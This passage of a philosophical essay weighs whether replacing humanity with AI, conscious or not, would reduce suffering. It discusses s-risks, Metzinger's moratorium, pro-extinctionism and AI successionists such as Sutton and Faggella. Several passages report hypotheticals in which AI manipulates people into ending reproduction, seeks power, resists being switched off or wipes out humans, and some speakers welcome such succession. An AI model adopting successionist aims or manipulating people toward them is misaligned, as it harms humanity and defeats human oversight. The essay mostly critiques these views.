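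So informed people could disagree about whether p is above or below 5.6 percent, and they might never find out who was right. Once people were gone, a machine civilization that felt nothing would have no sympathy to prompt it to check whether any of its parts were suffering, and nobody else would be there to check.

### How a machine civilization could come to suffer

A risk of astronomical suffering, or s-risk, is the risk of a future with severe suffering on a far larger scale than any in Earth's history. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, describe three ways a superintelligent AI could cause such suffering.

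**Suffering subroutines.** A powerful AI might build worker robots and smaller programs to do its work. Pain evolved because it guides behaviour, and it may be the simplest way to do that, so the AI might build workers that feel pain. They might feel little joy. Sotala and Gloor draw on a psychological theory that negative emotions trigger specific responses, such as flight, whereas joy encourages play and building skills and friendships. As a central planner, the AI may need its workers to avoid danger but have little use for play.

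**Mind crime.** To study human psychology, an AI might simulate people in enough detail for the simulations to be conscious, and then delete them. It might also rerun the evolution of life on Earth to estimate how common aliens are, and so repeat the suffering of countless animals. Or it might create suffering minds as hostages to pressure a rival who cares about them.

In a **flawed realization**, an AI has values close to human ones but with a serious mistake. Sotala and Gloor give the example of Victorians who opposed anaesthesia in childbirth because it might cause improper dreams. An AI that learned its values partly from such people could preserve a great deal of pain for a pointless reason.

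An unconscious AI that replaced humanity could still cause suffering if it simulated people who can feel, a problem known as mind crime. A successor is therefore non-conscious only if none of its parts and nothing it simulates can feel, which is much harder to achieve than making the ruling machine itself unconscious.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, Brian Tomasik, who cares most about preventing suffering, asks whether the robots that build an AI's factories would feel pain. He finds it plausible that they would feel something like stress or fear if they used roughly the same methods as animals to navigate and avoid danger. A robot could perhaps switch off its fear before a dangerous job, but it might still be distressed at losing its head because it could then no longer serve its master.

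He also sees reasons for expecting less suffering. Once a factory is running, it may need only simple machines that repeat fixed steps, with no hunger, predators or quarrels. He quotes the philosopher Susan Schneider, who argues that a superintelligence might not need consciousness. People need conscious attention mostly for unfamiliar tasks, and a machine that has mastered everything could work like an experienced driver on a familiar road. Tomasik sympathizes with the general idea but thinks some machines would still have to deal with surprises, do research and plan for an alien invasion. He also thinks it chauvinistic to deny consciousness to an agent far more intelligent than oneself. His warning against prejudice is fair, but a system may still be intelligent without being conscious, as Hoel's lookup table showed.

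M could be very large. Assuming the first digital mind was a machine-learning system created by 2040, the median participant in Caviola and Saad's survey expected digital minds together to have as much capacity for welfare as a billion people within five years of its creation. Beckers adds in *AAAI* that each machine might suffer far more intensely than a person can. He argues that if we believe machines could be much more intelligent than people, we have no grounds for ruling out that they could suffer much more too. They might also think so fast that an experiment that goes wrong for a few seconds would feel like years of pain.

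Beckers's comparison with intelligence shows only that more intense suffering is conceivable. We measure intelligence partly by what it achieves, and we have no similar way to tell that pain can keep increasing. But his conclusion about total suffering doesn't require more intense pain, because a billion copies of one suffering program would be enough.

### A rogue AI or a human-inspired one?

If people survive for long, they will probably have powerful AI systems of their own. The choice may then be between a rogue AI that has replaced humanity and an AI that pursues human goals. Tomasik compares how much suffering each might cause over the long term, using arbitrary units and figures he calls "made-up". In the table, higher numbers mean more suffering, and the totals are sums of his entries.

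| Source of suffering | Rogue AI | Human-inspired AI |
|---|---|---|
| Suffering subroutines | 20 | 30 |
| Experiments and scientific simulations | 80 | 60 |
| Strange or extreme projects | 10 | – |
| Wild animals that environmentalists preserve | – | 0.2 |
| Simulations of nature | – | 3 |
| Simulations that people value, such as violent games | – | 100 |
| Sadists with access to computers | – | 15 |
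| Unforeseen ways of enlarging the universe | 100 | 70 |
| Unforeseen ways of reducing suffering | – | −50 |
| **Total** | **210** | **228.2** |

The figure for experiments is lower in the right-hand column because humans have empathy. Tomasik compares this with today's efforts to reduce the pain of laboratory animals. But people's goals for the future are also more demanding than a rogue AI's. An AI that only makes paperclips needs to do nothing more with each one after making it, whereas a pleasant simulated life needs constant computing, and some simulations might contain monsters that feel pain when a player strikes them.

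The difference of 18 units means very little, since Tomasik says his analysis has "huge error bars". Changing a single guess can reverse or enlarge it. If the rogue AI wanted to minimize something, such as cancer, he thinks it could try to shrink the universe instead of enlarging it. He would then replace the 100 units with a reduction of perhaps 50, and the total would fall from 210 to 60.

Most of the suffering in both columns takes place inside computers. If computers can't feel anything, both totals fall sharply, and the rogue AI would have few victims other than the people and animals it harms while taking over. The table therefore gives no general reason to prefer replacement. It does suggest that human survival could lead to far more suffering than humans themselves experience, which the table doesn't list.

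Tomasik thinks the greatest danger may come from an AI whose goals are nearly, but not quite, human. Such an AI might fill the galaxy with simulated people but leave out details to save computing power, causing those people to suffer from mental disorders. An AI with random goals would have almost no reason to create anything like a human being. An attempt to build worthy successors could therefore turn out worse if it almost succeeded than if it failed completely.

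### The animals left behind

In the example, animals suffer equally whether or not people survive. This is unlikely if only people vanish. Farming would presumably stop, and with it the slaughter of an estimated 68 billion animals a year (a 2012 figure cited by Sotala and Gloor). Many of these animals would starve in their sheds, adding to the suffering caused by the transition. Wild animals would then spread into the overgrown fields. Tomasik (2011) points out in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* that most wild animals die painfully soon after birth, so their spread may increase total suffering.

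Suppose animals suffer 2,000 units if people survive, 500 of them on farms. If replacement ends farming but wild animals spread enough to raise animal suffering to 2,700 units, total suffering is at least 2,740 units, compared with 2,600 if people survive. Replacement then increases suffering even if the machines certainly feel nothing.

The result is the opposite if the machines cover the land with factories and solar panels and no animals remain. Replacement then removes all 2,000 units of animal suffering, and p can be as high as 25.6 percent. Tomasik would probably count the loss of the animals as a gain. He thinks ants benefit on the whole when someone builds an art gallery on their field, because their lives contain so much suffering. Others may doubt that ants suffer at all, and insects are so numerous that this doubt alone could determine the result.

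Even if every animal disappeared, sentient life might evolve again. Tomasik remarks that bacteria left on a planet for long enough might evolve into more intelligent animals and develop calculus. The Earth probably has hundreds of millions of years left in which this could happen. If there is a 10 percent chance that new animals will suffer 2,000 units, the expected suffering on an Earth without animals is 200 units.

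### Expansion into space

The figures so far would be tiny compared with those for a civilization that settled other planets. Sotala and Gloor cite estimates that a single star could support 10<sup>25</sup> minds and that humanity could reach tens of millions of galaxies. If even a small fraction of these minds lived in misery, they would suffer more than everyone in history combined.

Tomasik thinks there is about a 70 percent chance that expansion into space by humans or their descendants would cause more suffering than it reduces. People might, for example, carry wild animals to other planets or use the energy of stars to run simulations. They might also rescue suffering aliens, but nobody has found any, and he doubts that humanity would pay for the missions. He counts only suffering and not happiness, so his estimate doesn't show whether expansion would be good on a classical utilitarian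 view.

Human expansion could still reduce suffering if it kept crueller aliens out. Suppose humans would cause half a unit of suffering, aliens would cause one unit, and only humans could keep the aliens out. Human expansion then reduces expected suffering if the chance of aliens coming is above 50 percent. But humans might lose control to a rogue AI or to ruthless competitors. If there is an even chance of this, and whoever takes control would cause one unit, the expected harm of human expansion rises to 0.75 units. Expansion then reduces expected suffering only if the chance of aliens coming is above 75 percent. Tomasik finds it hard to be that confident that they would come.

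The same figures apply to replacement. Suppose the machines that replace humanity also expand, and cause one unit of suffering if they are sentient and none if they aren't. Their expected harm is then p, the probability that they are sentient. This is less than the 0.75 from human expansion if p is below 75 percent, a much higher limit than 5.6 percent. But if people would have stayed on Earth and no aliens would have come, the machines create a galaxy-scale risk that wouldn't otherwise exist, and p would have to be almost zero for replacement to reduce expected suffering. Who would expand therefore matters at least as much as whether the machines are sentient.

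Tomasik thinks opponents of human expansion have only a tiny chance of stopping it and would do better to accept it in return for concessions, such as a ban on simulations that contain suffering. The same approach could lower S in the inequality, and a better human future would make replacement harder to justify.

### Could unfeeling machines prevent suffering?

If only the machines' own experiences counted, strict negative utilitarians would have no reason to prefer machines to an empty universe. But they do have a reason if sentient life might evolve again, because machines could monitor lifeless planets and destroy the first cells. Machines could also occupy planets that cruel civilizations would otherwise use.

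If the machines prevented 400 units of suffering in this way, the limit in the original example would rise from 5.6 to 9.6 percent. But guarding a large region takes many machines, which increases the suffering if they turn out to be sentient. If M rises to 100,000 as a result, the limit falls to 0.96 percent.

Unfeeling machines have no compassion, so they would prevent suffering only by accident or if their makers gave them that goal. Tomasik considers one such accident, in which an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips spreads through the galaxy and consumes planets where wildlife is suffering. But he argues that such an AI would have to be generally intelligent, so it would also do science, perhaps including experiments on sentient creatures, and build robots that might feel pain. He adds that life on a planet captures only a tiny fraction of its star's energy. Machines could use far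 more of it, so even a low rate of suffering among them might add up to more than they prevent.

Giving the machines the goal of reducing suffering could expose them to extortion. Sotala and Gloor note that if one superintelligence wants to reduce suffering, others can threaten to create suffering unless it does what they want. The machines would be safe from this only if they had no powerful rivals.

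### Metzinger's moratorium

Not building conscious machines would remove most of the risk. In *Artificial Suffering*, Metzinger (2021) proposes a worldwide ban until 2050 on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it. He wants governments to fund research on suffering in the meantime, and to end or extend the ban depending on the results.

1. Nobody should risk increasing the total amount of suffering in the universe without very good reasons, least of all if the increase could be dramatic and irreversible.
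2. Artificial consciousness carries such a risk, and we can't yet calculate how large it is.
3. Anyone who wants to prevent an explosion of artificial suffering should therefore also want to reduce our ignorance about it.

He thinks one explosion of suffering already happened, when evolution produced animals with complex nervous systems, and he wants to prevent a second one in machines.

Metzinger also lists four conditions that a system must meet in order to suffer.

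- It has conscious experiences.
- It has a conscious model of itself, so that it experiences a pain as its own.
- Some of its states feel bad, in the sense that it wants them to end.
- It can't experience these states as mere representations. Metzinger compares this with looking through a window without seeing the glass.

According to Metzinger, blocking any one of the four conditions for suffering would prevent it. An engineer could therefore build machines that are conscious but never suffer, for instance by letting them recognize that their pain signals are only signals. Metzinger mentions that this might require more computing and make the machines less efficient, so competing companies might not do it. The safeguard also depends on his theory of the self, and he says we have no good theory of consciousness yet. Blocking several conditions at once would be safer.

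Beckers supports a ban for a different reason. He argues that humanity can be sure of preventing artificial suffering by never trying to build conscious AI, whereas any acceptable way of continuing human life might lead to extreme suffering in the far future. This contrast depends on his assumption that it would be unacceptable for people to stop having children. Pro-extinctionists reject that assumption, so they consider future human suffering avoidable too and could use his argument against creating people as well as conscious machines.

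*Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024) objects that Metzinger's argument rests on a category error and is unsound as stated. But an argument from risk doesn't require knowing that machines can suffer. To defeat it, a critic has to show that they can't suffer or that the chance is negligible, which would also lower p and so strengthen the case for replacement.

The ban covers only people who aim at consciousness or know that they risk it, so a company convinced that its products feel nothing could carry on as before. Caviola and Saad's participants were split on whether people would create digital minds deliberately or as by-products of other work. Their views on a moratorium until 2040 were mixed but leaned slightly in favour. Supporters thought it would give people time to prepare, while opponents feared that digital minds would arrive later, when more was at stake.

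Metzinger's ban would allow a civilization of unfeeling machines, since it concerns only conscious ones. But his first premise makes it hard to justify replacing humanity now, because nobody can yet show that the replacements would feel nothing. Human survival also risks a dramatic increase in suffering, as a supporter of replacement might point out, but it would leave people able to change course if they learned more about which machines suffer.

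## Who wants humanity replaced by AI, and for what reasons?

The best-known people who publicly welcome replacement by AI hope for more intelligence, further progress or richer minds than ours, and aren't trying to reduce suffering. Researchers who give priority to reducing suffering, such as Gloor and Tomasik, mostly recommend safer AI and compromise with people who want humanity to continue.

### Three verdicts on extinction by superintelligence

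Torres asks what would be bad about a superintelligent AI ending humanity. Nearly everyone agrees it would be bad at least to the extent that people suffered or died early against their will. Equivalence, further-loss and pro-extinctionist views differ on what else matters.

Torres describes a catastrophe that kills more and more people over a week until no one is left, and graphs how bad the situation is against the number of deaths. The line rises as people die, and most people on all three sides would accept this part. They disagree about what happens to the line when the last person dies.

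- On equivalence views, it levels off. One possible reason is that nobody is left to be harmed by humanity's absence.
- On further-loss views, it jumps, because humanity's whole future has now gone too. For someone like Parfit, the jump is far larger than everything before it.
- On pro-extinctionist views, it falls, because no one will suffer any more.

A pro-extinctionist may think a catastrophe that kills almost everyone is worse than one that kills everyone, and still wish for neither to happen.

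These are the three views' verdicts on different ways for humanity to end. Torres discusses instant death only for equivalence views, but the other two entries in that column follow from the views themselves.

| View | Violent attack | Instant, painless killing | Everyone freely stops having children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Very bad, because of the suffering and early deaths | Bad if death harms the person who dies | Not bad |
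| Further-loss | Very bad, often mainly because of the lost future | Very bad | Very bad |
| Pro-extinctionist (most versions) | Terrible process, better end state | Wrongful process, better end state | Good |

The entry on instant killing for equivalence views depends on an old dispute about whether death harms the person who dies. Epicurus held that it can't, because we no longer exist once it has happened. An equivalence theorist who agrees with him has trouble explaining what is bad about a painless weapon like the one in Smart's example, but one who thinks death deprives people of something does not.

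Voluntary extinction is harder to judge when an AI does the persuading. Torres supposes that the AI has a "superpower" of social manipulation, but says that equivalence theorists would have no objection if it used genuinely good arguments and coerced nobody. People might be unable to tell whether that condition was met, since an AI that could persuade everybody not to have children with good arguments could presumably do it with bad ones.

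Torres is an equivalence theorist, with some qualifications, but still wants humanity to work hard to prevent its own extinction, because the process could be worse than any ordinary disaster. People in hard times comfort one another by saying that it isn't the end of the world, which would be false in this case. The despair of people who knew what was coming would add to the suffering of the transition, so it also counts against replacement on a suffering-focused view. Torres adds that people are bad at grasping large death tolls. The difference between three and four murders feels much greater than the difference between 1,984,723 and 1,984,724 deaths in a war, though each is a difference of one person.

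Further-loss theorists disagree about what would be lost, and this affects how they would judge a non-conscious successor. Some mention unfinished projects, such as a complete scientific theory of the universe, which unfeeling machines might finish. The philosopher Günther Anders feared that extinction would be a "second death" for everyone who has already died, since nobody would remember them. Machines could keep records of the dead, but it's doubtful that this would have satisfied him. They could not replace the friendships, jokes and family celebrations that Scheffler lists, or the happiness of future people. Peter Singer, Nick Beckstead and Matthew Wage call the absence of future generations the worst thing about extinction, worse than billions of painful deaths. If those generations matter because of what people in them would experience, machines without experiences could not take their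 place.

### Why pro-extinctionists want humanity to end

Torres finds three main reasons for pro-extinctionism in the literature, and only two of them concern human suffering.

One reason is philosophical pessimism, the view of Schopenhauer and his followers that existence is bad by its nature. Another is empirical pessimism, which holds that life could have been good but is in fact very bad. Torres supports it with figures on misery that would disappear along with humanity, including 735 million malnourished people, 280 million with depression and an estimated 50 million in modern slavery.

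The figures show how much suffering there is, but they don't show that humanity would be better off extinct, because they leave out everything good. A reviewer of the article pointed out that a growing number of well-off people is still progress, even if the number who suffer is growing too. Torres replies that suffering counts for more than happiness. So the statistics support pro-extinctionism only when combined with a view about how to weigh suffering, or with evidence that suffering already exceeds happiness. Torres finds it plausible that suffering exceeds happiness but isn't a pro-extinctionist.

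The third reason is environmental. The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, whose motto is "May we live long and die out", wants people to stop having children so that other species can recover. Its members would have little reason to welcome a machine civilization, because it might cover the forests with solar panels. Torres similarly says that pro-extinctionists would be especially pleased if an AI persuaded people to die out voluntarily and otherwise did little to the environment.

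Most pro-extinctionists condemn mass killing. Many explicitly rule out any method that causes suffering, cuts lives short or violates people's rights, and Benatar accepts only an extinction that people choose. Torres bases this account on pro-extinctionists' published work, so it is weaker evidence about people who hold such views privately.

The Gaia Liberation Front, a fringe group that regards humanity as a cancer on the biosphere, calls for deliberately exterminating it. In May 2025, a man with antinatalist views bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four other people. Benatar's antinatalist argument doesn't support such an attack, because it doesn't permit killing people who already exist.

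### What suffering-focused researchers recommend

Gloor's reply to Metzinger appeared on the blog of the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with preventing astronomical suffering. Researchers there write in their own names, so the reply isn't the center's official position. In it, he defends his preference for a widely supported future over universal antinatalism.

One of Gloor's practical reasons is that it is already hard to give a powerful AI the right goals, and it won't get easier if rival groups are racing to install their own. He suggests that a joint project could help people understand their own values, settle some of their disagreements, and look for a compromise on the rest that gives everyone close to what they most want.

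An invented example shows why a strict negative utilitarian might accept such a compromise. Suppose that most people want a future containing 600 units of suffering, and a small group would prefer an empty universe. If the group fights for its own plan, it has a 2 percent chance of success, so the expected suffering is 588 units (98 percent of 600). If it cooperates, the others agree to measures that reduce the suffering to 400 units. Cooperation leads to less expected suffering unless the group's chance of winning is above one in three, even before counting the suffering that a fight would cause.

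Gloor's other practical reason is that a plan for an excellent future can go badly wrong. He thinks people who want to reduce suffering may do the most good by guarding against such failures. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that a flawed AI will cause 100,000 units of suffering. That risk adds 1,000 expected units, more than the 600 in the future most people want. Halving it would prevent 500 expected units, compared with 200 from the compromise. People focused on suffering could work on AI safety without persuading anyone that happiness doesn't matter, because almost nobody wants the flawed AI.

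Gloor criticises people who would reject a near-utopia because it still contains some suffering. He compares them to a spoiled child who gets a new car for their birthday and complains about its colour, the day after walking away unhurt from an accident in the old one. A strict negative utilitarian will still rank an empty universe above the near-utopia, but the comparison gives her a good reason to support the near-utopia when an empty universe isn't an option.

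This kind of argument depends on the group being weak, because a group that could certainly bring about an empty universe would gain nothing from the compromise. However, Gloor doesn't rely on bargaining alone. He thinks that people's life goals and what gives their lives meaning are also very important, and that a view which considers only suffering and happiness misses them. He could therefore object to ending humanity even if nobody could resist. The Center for Reducing Suffering leaves room for the same answer when it says that giving priority to reducing suffering can be combined with values that forbid destroying the world.

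### The argument that succession is inevitable

Supporters of AI succession start from different concerns. One of the most prominent is Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honor, in 2025. In an interview that year with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave a four-part argument that succession is inevitable.

1. No government or organization gives humanity a single point of view that dominates, and people don't agree on how the world should be run.
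2. Researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence, and will go on to superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings around will inevitably gain resources and power.

He concludes that power will pass to AI or to humans augmented by it. Patel accepted all four steps but pointed out that succession could lead to many different futures, some much worse than others.

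The fourth step seems less certain than Sutton suggests. Intelligence helps people gain power, but ministers often have cleverer advisers who never replace them. A machine might also be designed not to seek power. Sutton could reply that somebody will eventually build one that does, because nobody can stop everyone. That makes the first step the most important, and it describes a political problem that people might partly solve, for instance by agreeing to limit certain kinds of AI.

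Sutton's reasons for welcoming succession are separate from the claim that it is inevitable, which would not justify welcoming it even if true. People have tried for thousands of years to understand their own minds, and he thinks building an intelligent machine would be a great success in that effort. He also sees the creation of designed minds as one of four great stages of the universe, after dust formed stars, stars made planets, and planets gave rise to life. Living things copy themselves without understanding how they work, whereas designed minds could be understood and changed, and could design further minds. Sutton thinks we can choose whether to see them as our offspring and be proud of them, or to be horrified because they aren't us.

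Patel objected that kinship isn't enough, since the Nazis were human and people would be very worried about handing power to a future generation of them. He thinks people should give AI good values, much as parents try to raise honest children without choosing their careers. Sutton asked whether there are any values everyone could agree on. He warned against feeling entitled to control the future because humans were here first, and added that humanity's record is far from perfect.

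Sutton comes closest in the discussion to a suffering-focused argument when he calls the present situation "pretty bad" and says this makes him open to change. But he doesn't claim that human life contains too much suffering to be worth continuing, or that AI would suffer less.

Sutton also says it is very important that change be voluntary. This is hard to reconcile with his argument that succession is inevitable. If no one can coordinate humanity well enough to prevent succession, it isn't clear who could ensure that it happens only with people's consent. His remarks elsewhere are less reassuring. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, a digest of a *Wall Street Journal* essay, quotes him comparing AIs to children and asking whether parents would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing. When asked whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity, he answered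 that he didn't think there was "anything sacred about human DNA".

A person can agree that human DNA isn't sacred and still object to killing humans, since people usually have other reasons for wanting to stay alive. The comparison between AI successors and children is also weaker than it sounds, because parents don't normally expect their children to kill everyone else.

### A symposium on worthy successors

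David A. Price, who wrote the *Wall Street Journal* essay, calls people with such views the "cheerful apocalyptics", according to Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*. Others call them AI successionists. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) shows, in its account of a September 2025 symposium in New York, that they don't all want the same thing.

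The organizer, Daniel Faggella, is a market researcher who specializes in AI. He also hosts a podcast about how to "define and create a worthy successor", according to the notes for *Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place*, his episode with Sutton. According to Vox, his talk compared humanity to a torch that carries the flame of consciousness, meaning the capacity for experience and moral value. He suggested that if AI could carry the flame much further, and have blissful experiences beyond anything we can imagine, perhaps we should let it. He thought it silly to tie all our moral aspirations forever to "23 chromosomes".

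Some of the guests wanted to merge with machines. A biologist hoped that AI would work out how to do this and then direct its own evolution and ours, though he expected only a select group of people to make the transition. A researcher at a major AI company said it would be fine if no humans survived. He reasoned that AI systems learn from human writing, so in a sense the human spirit would live on.

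According to Vox, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, who founded the effective accelerationism (e/acc) movement, has faith in the universe's drive towards ever more intelligent systems. He wants people to help by developing AI as fast as possible, and has written that the movement "has no particular allegiance to the biological substrate".

These ideas have some influence. Staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and think tanks that help shape American AI policy attended the symposium, but attendance doesn't show agreement. One speaker, former congressman Brad Carson, said he wanted AI to remain a tool for human flourishing. Faggella told Carson he was in "probably the only room in the country where most people disagree with you". The reporter also expects the average person to find succession repugnant. Both remarks are guesses rather than poll results, but they carry more weight because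 one comes from a supporter of succession and the other from a critic.

The reporter objects that value is always value to someone, so when people ask whether AI would be more valuable than humanity, we should ask to whom. This is a strong reply to Verdon, since the amount of intelligence in the universe presumably doesn't matter to the universe. It is weaker against Faggella, because blissful machines would value their own lives. A similar objection applies to the claim that an empty universe would be better than human survival, since nobody would be there for whom it was better. Benatar answers by comparing what happens to the people who would otherwise have existed, while an impersonal negative utilitarian denies that an outcome must be better for someone to be better.

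### Must the successors be conscious?

Faggella's argument, at least as Vox reports it, requires conscious successors. If humanity matters because it carries consciousness forward, he would have no reason to prefer a non-conscious civilization, however intelligent, to human survival.

Sutton's position is less clear. When he discusses succession with Patel, he talks about intelligence, understanding and design, but never says that the successors must have experiences. He seems to expect them to be conscious, since he said in an older remark, quoted in *Can Humanity Survive AI*, that "our consciousness, if you will" can go on without biological humans. But he mentions consciousness in passing, alongside understanding and intelligence, so we can't tell whether he would object if the successors lacked it.

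The researcher who thought that human writing preserves the human spirit gave a reason that doesn't require AI to be conscious, because a language model learns from the same books whether or not it feels anything. But libraries also preserve what people wrote, and few would say that humanity had survived if only its libraries remained.

If consciousness takes up resources without improving performance, competition between machines could eliminate it. An accelerationist might instead expect conscious machines to outcompete unfeeling ones, so that our successors would end up conscious. That claim would need evidence, especially if Schneider is right that a superintelligence might not need consciousness.

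The supporters of these views therefore want quite different futures, even when all of them would accept the end of *Homo sapiens*.

| Who | What they want | Must the successors be conscious? | Would an empty universe do as well? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sutton | More intelligence and understanding | He doesn't say | No |
| Faggella | Consciousness and moral value carried further | Yes | No |
| Verdon | Ever more intelligent systems | He shows no sign of requiring it | No |
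| Tännsjö and Shiller | Happier or better lives | Yes | No |
| Voluntary Human Extinction Movement | A recovering biosphere | It wants no successors | No, because other species should live on |
| Strict negative utilitarians | Less suffering | No, and unfeeling ones are safer | Yes |

Only the strict negative utilitarians in the last row consider an empty universe as good as a successful machine civilization. Most of the others would consider an empty universe a failure. The successionists' enthusiasm for expansion should also worry anyone with a suffering-focused view. Faggella hopes that machines will spread experience far beyond what humans could, but that experience could include misery as well as bliss. If their makers didn't care whether the machines were conscious, they would also have no reason to check whether the machines suffered.

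### Machine heirs as an insurance policy

Andrea Lavazza and Murilo Vilaça propose AI successors as a fallback in case humanity goes extinct, for example through runaway climate change or an uncontrollable pandemic. They regard human extinction as a tragedy. *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, a commentary on their article, compares the proposal to an insurance policy.

The commentary questions whether the policy is worth the money, since people could put the same effort into preventing extinction. The policy may also fail if the catastrophe is a rogue superintelligence, because such an AI could interfere with the successors or take the computing power they need. Lavazza and Vilaça reply that successors ready in time might stop the rogue AI. The commentary answers that friendly machines capable of that could presumably save humanity too.

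A defender can still say that having no plan for the worst case would be irresponsible. The commentary accepts this point and discusses how valuable the successors' world would be. Lavazza and Vilaça seem to allow that the successors might have no experiences and yet be psychologically continuous with us. Psychological continuity is a chain of connected memories, beliefs and desires, which some philosophers think is what makes someone the same person over time. If a machine could have such states without feeling anything, a person might survive as an unconscious machine. She might even benefit, if knowledge, achievement or satisfied desires are good for people regardless of what they feel.

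The commentary questions this with two thought experiments. In the first, doctors could extend your life considerably, but you would spend the extra years like a sleepwalker, unaware of anything you did. You might become a superb pianist or finish your novel, though neither you nor anyone else would consciously read it. Few people would want those years. The second describes a world of systems like AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, each making unprecedented advances in its own field of science or culture, with no conscious observer. The commentary questions whether such a world would have much value, and concludes that the case for successors would be far stronger if they were conscious.

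The test suggests that unconscious years are worth little or nothing, but not that they are bad. Someone who had to choose between ten years of sleepwalking and ten years of agony would surely choose sleepwalking. A strict negative utilitarian reasons the same way, valuing the unfeeling civilization at zero and human survival below zero.

But Lavazza and Vilaça's machines would take over only after humanity had died out, so the alternative to them is an empty universe, not human survival. If only experience matters, unfeeling machines would be no better or worse than nothing. Conscious machines, the option favored in the commentary, make the policy more attractive to a classical utilitarian who expects them to be happy, but less attractive to a strict negative utilitarian, because a future that would have been harmless might now contain suffering.

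### A utilitarian argument against delaying AI

Many people who want to slow down AI development appeal to the size of the future. If extinction would eliminate trillions of good lives, reducing the risk by even a tiny amount seems to justify a long delay. Some utilitarians object that this argument applies to asteroids but not straightforwardly to AI, because an asteroid could leave nothing behind, while an AI that replaced humanity might build its own civilization. If its members had good lives, an impartial utilitarian should count those lives too, rather than favor the human future just because it belongs to our species.

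The objection leaves three ways to defend delay on utilitarian grounds. The machines might not be conscious, they might suffer terribly, or they might care less than humans about creating good lives. Critics of delay reply that we know too little about the goals of future machines to assume they would care less. That is a fair reply, but we also know too little to assume that the two futures are equally good. Our ignorance might be a reason to wait until we know more, because replacement would be very hard to reverse.

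The earlier figures show how much depends on whether the machines are conscious. Human survival contained 900 units of happiness and 600 of suffering. Suppose the machines would have 2,000 units of happiness and 1,500 of suffering if they are conscious, and none of either if they aren't. Let q be the probability that they are conscious. This comparison leaves out the harm of the takeover.

- For a classical utilitarian, human survival is worth 300 and the machine civilization has an expected value of 500q. Human survival is better if q is below 60 percent.
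- For a strict negative utilitarian, human survival is worth −600 and the machine civilization −1,500q. Human survival is better if q is above 40 percent.

If the probability that the machines are conscious is below 40 percent, the classical utilitarian has a reason to delay them because they probably aren't conscious, and the strict negative utilitarian prefers them for the same reason. Between 40 and 60 percent, both prefer human survival. Above 60 percent, the classical utilitarian prefers the machines and the strict negative utilitarian has a reason to delay them. The exact thresholds depend on invented figures, but two people can evidently agree on every fact about the machines and still disagree about whether to delay them.

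People alive today also have a stake in this decision, whatever the machines would feel. Advanced AI might lead to cures for ageing and disease, and if it were delayed by several decades, many of these people would die before the cures arrived. Someone who thinks the risk of extinction is fairly low might therefore want faster development for her own sake and her family's. She accepts some risk that humanity will be replaced, though she doesn't want that, because she hopes people will live longer.
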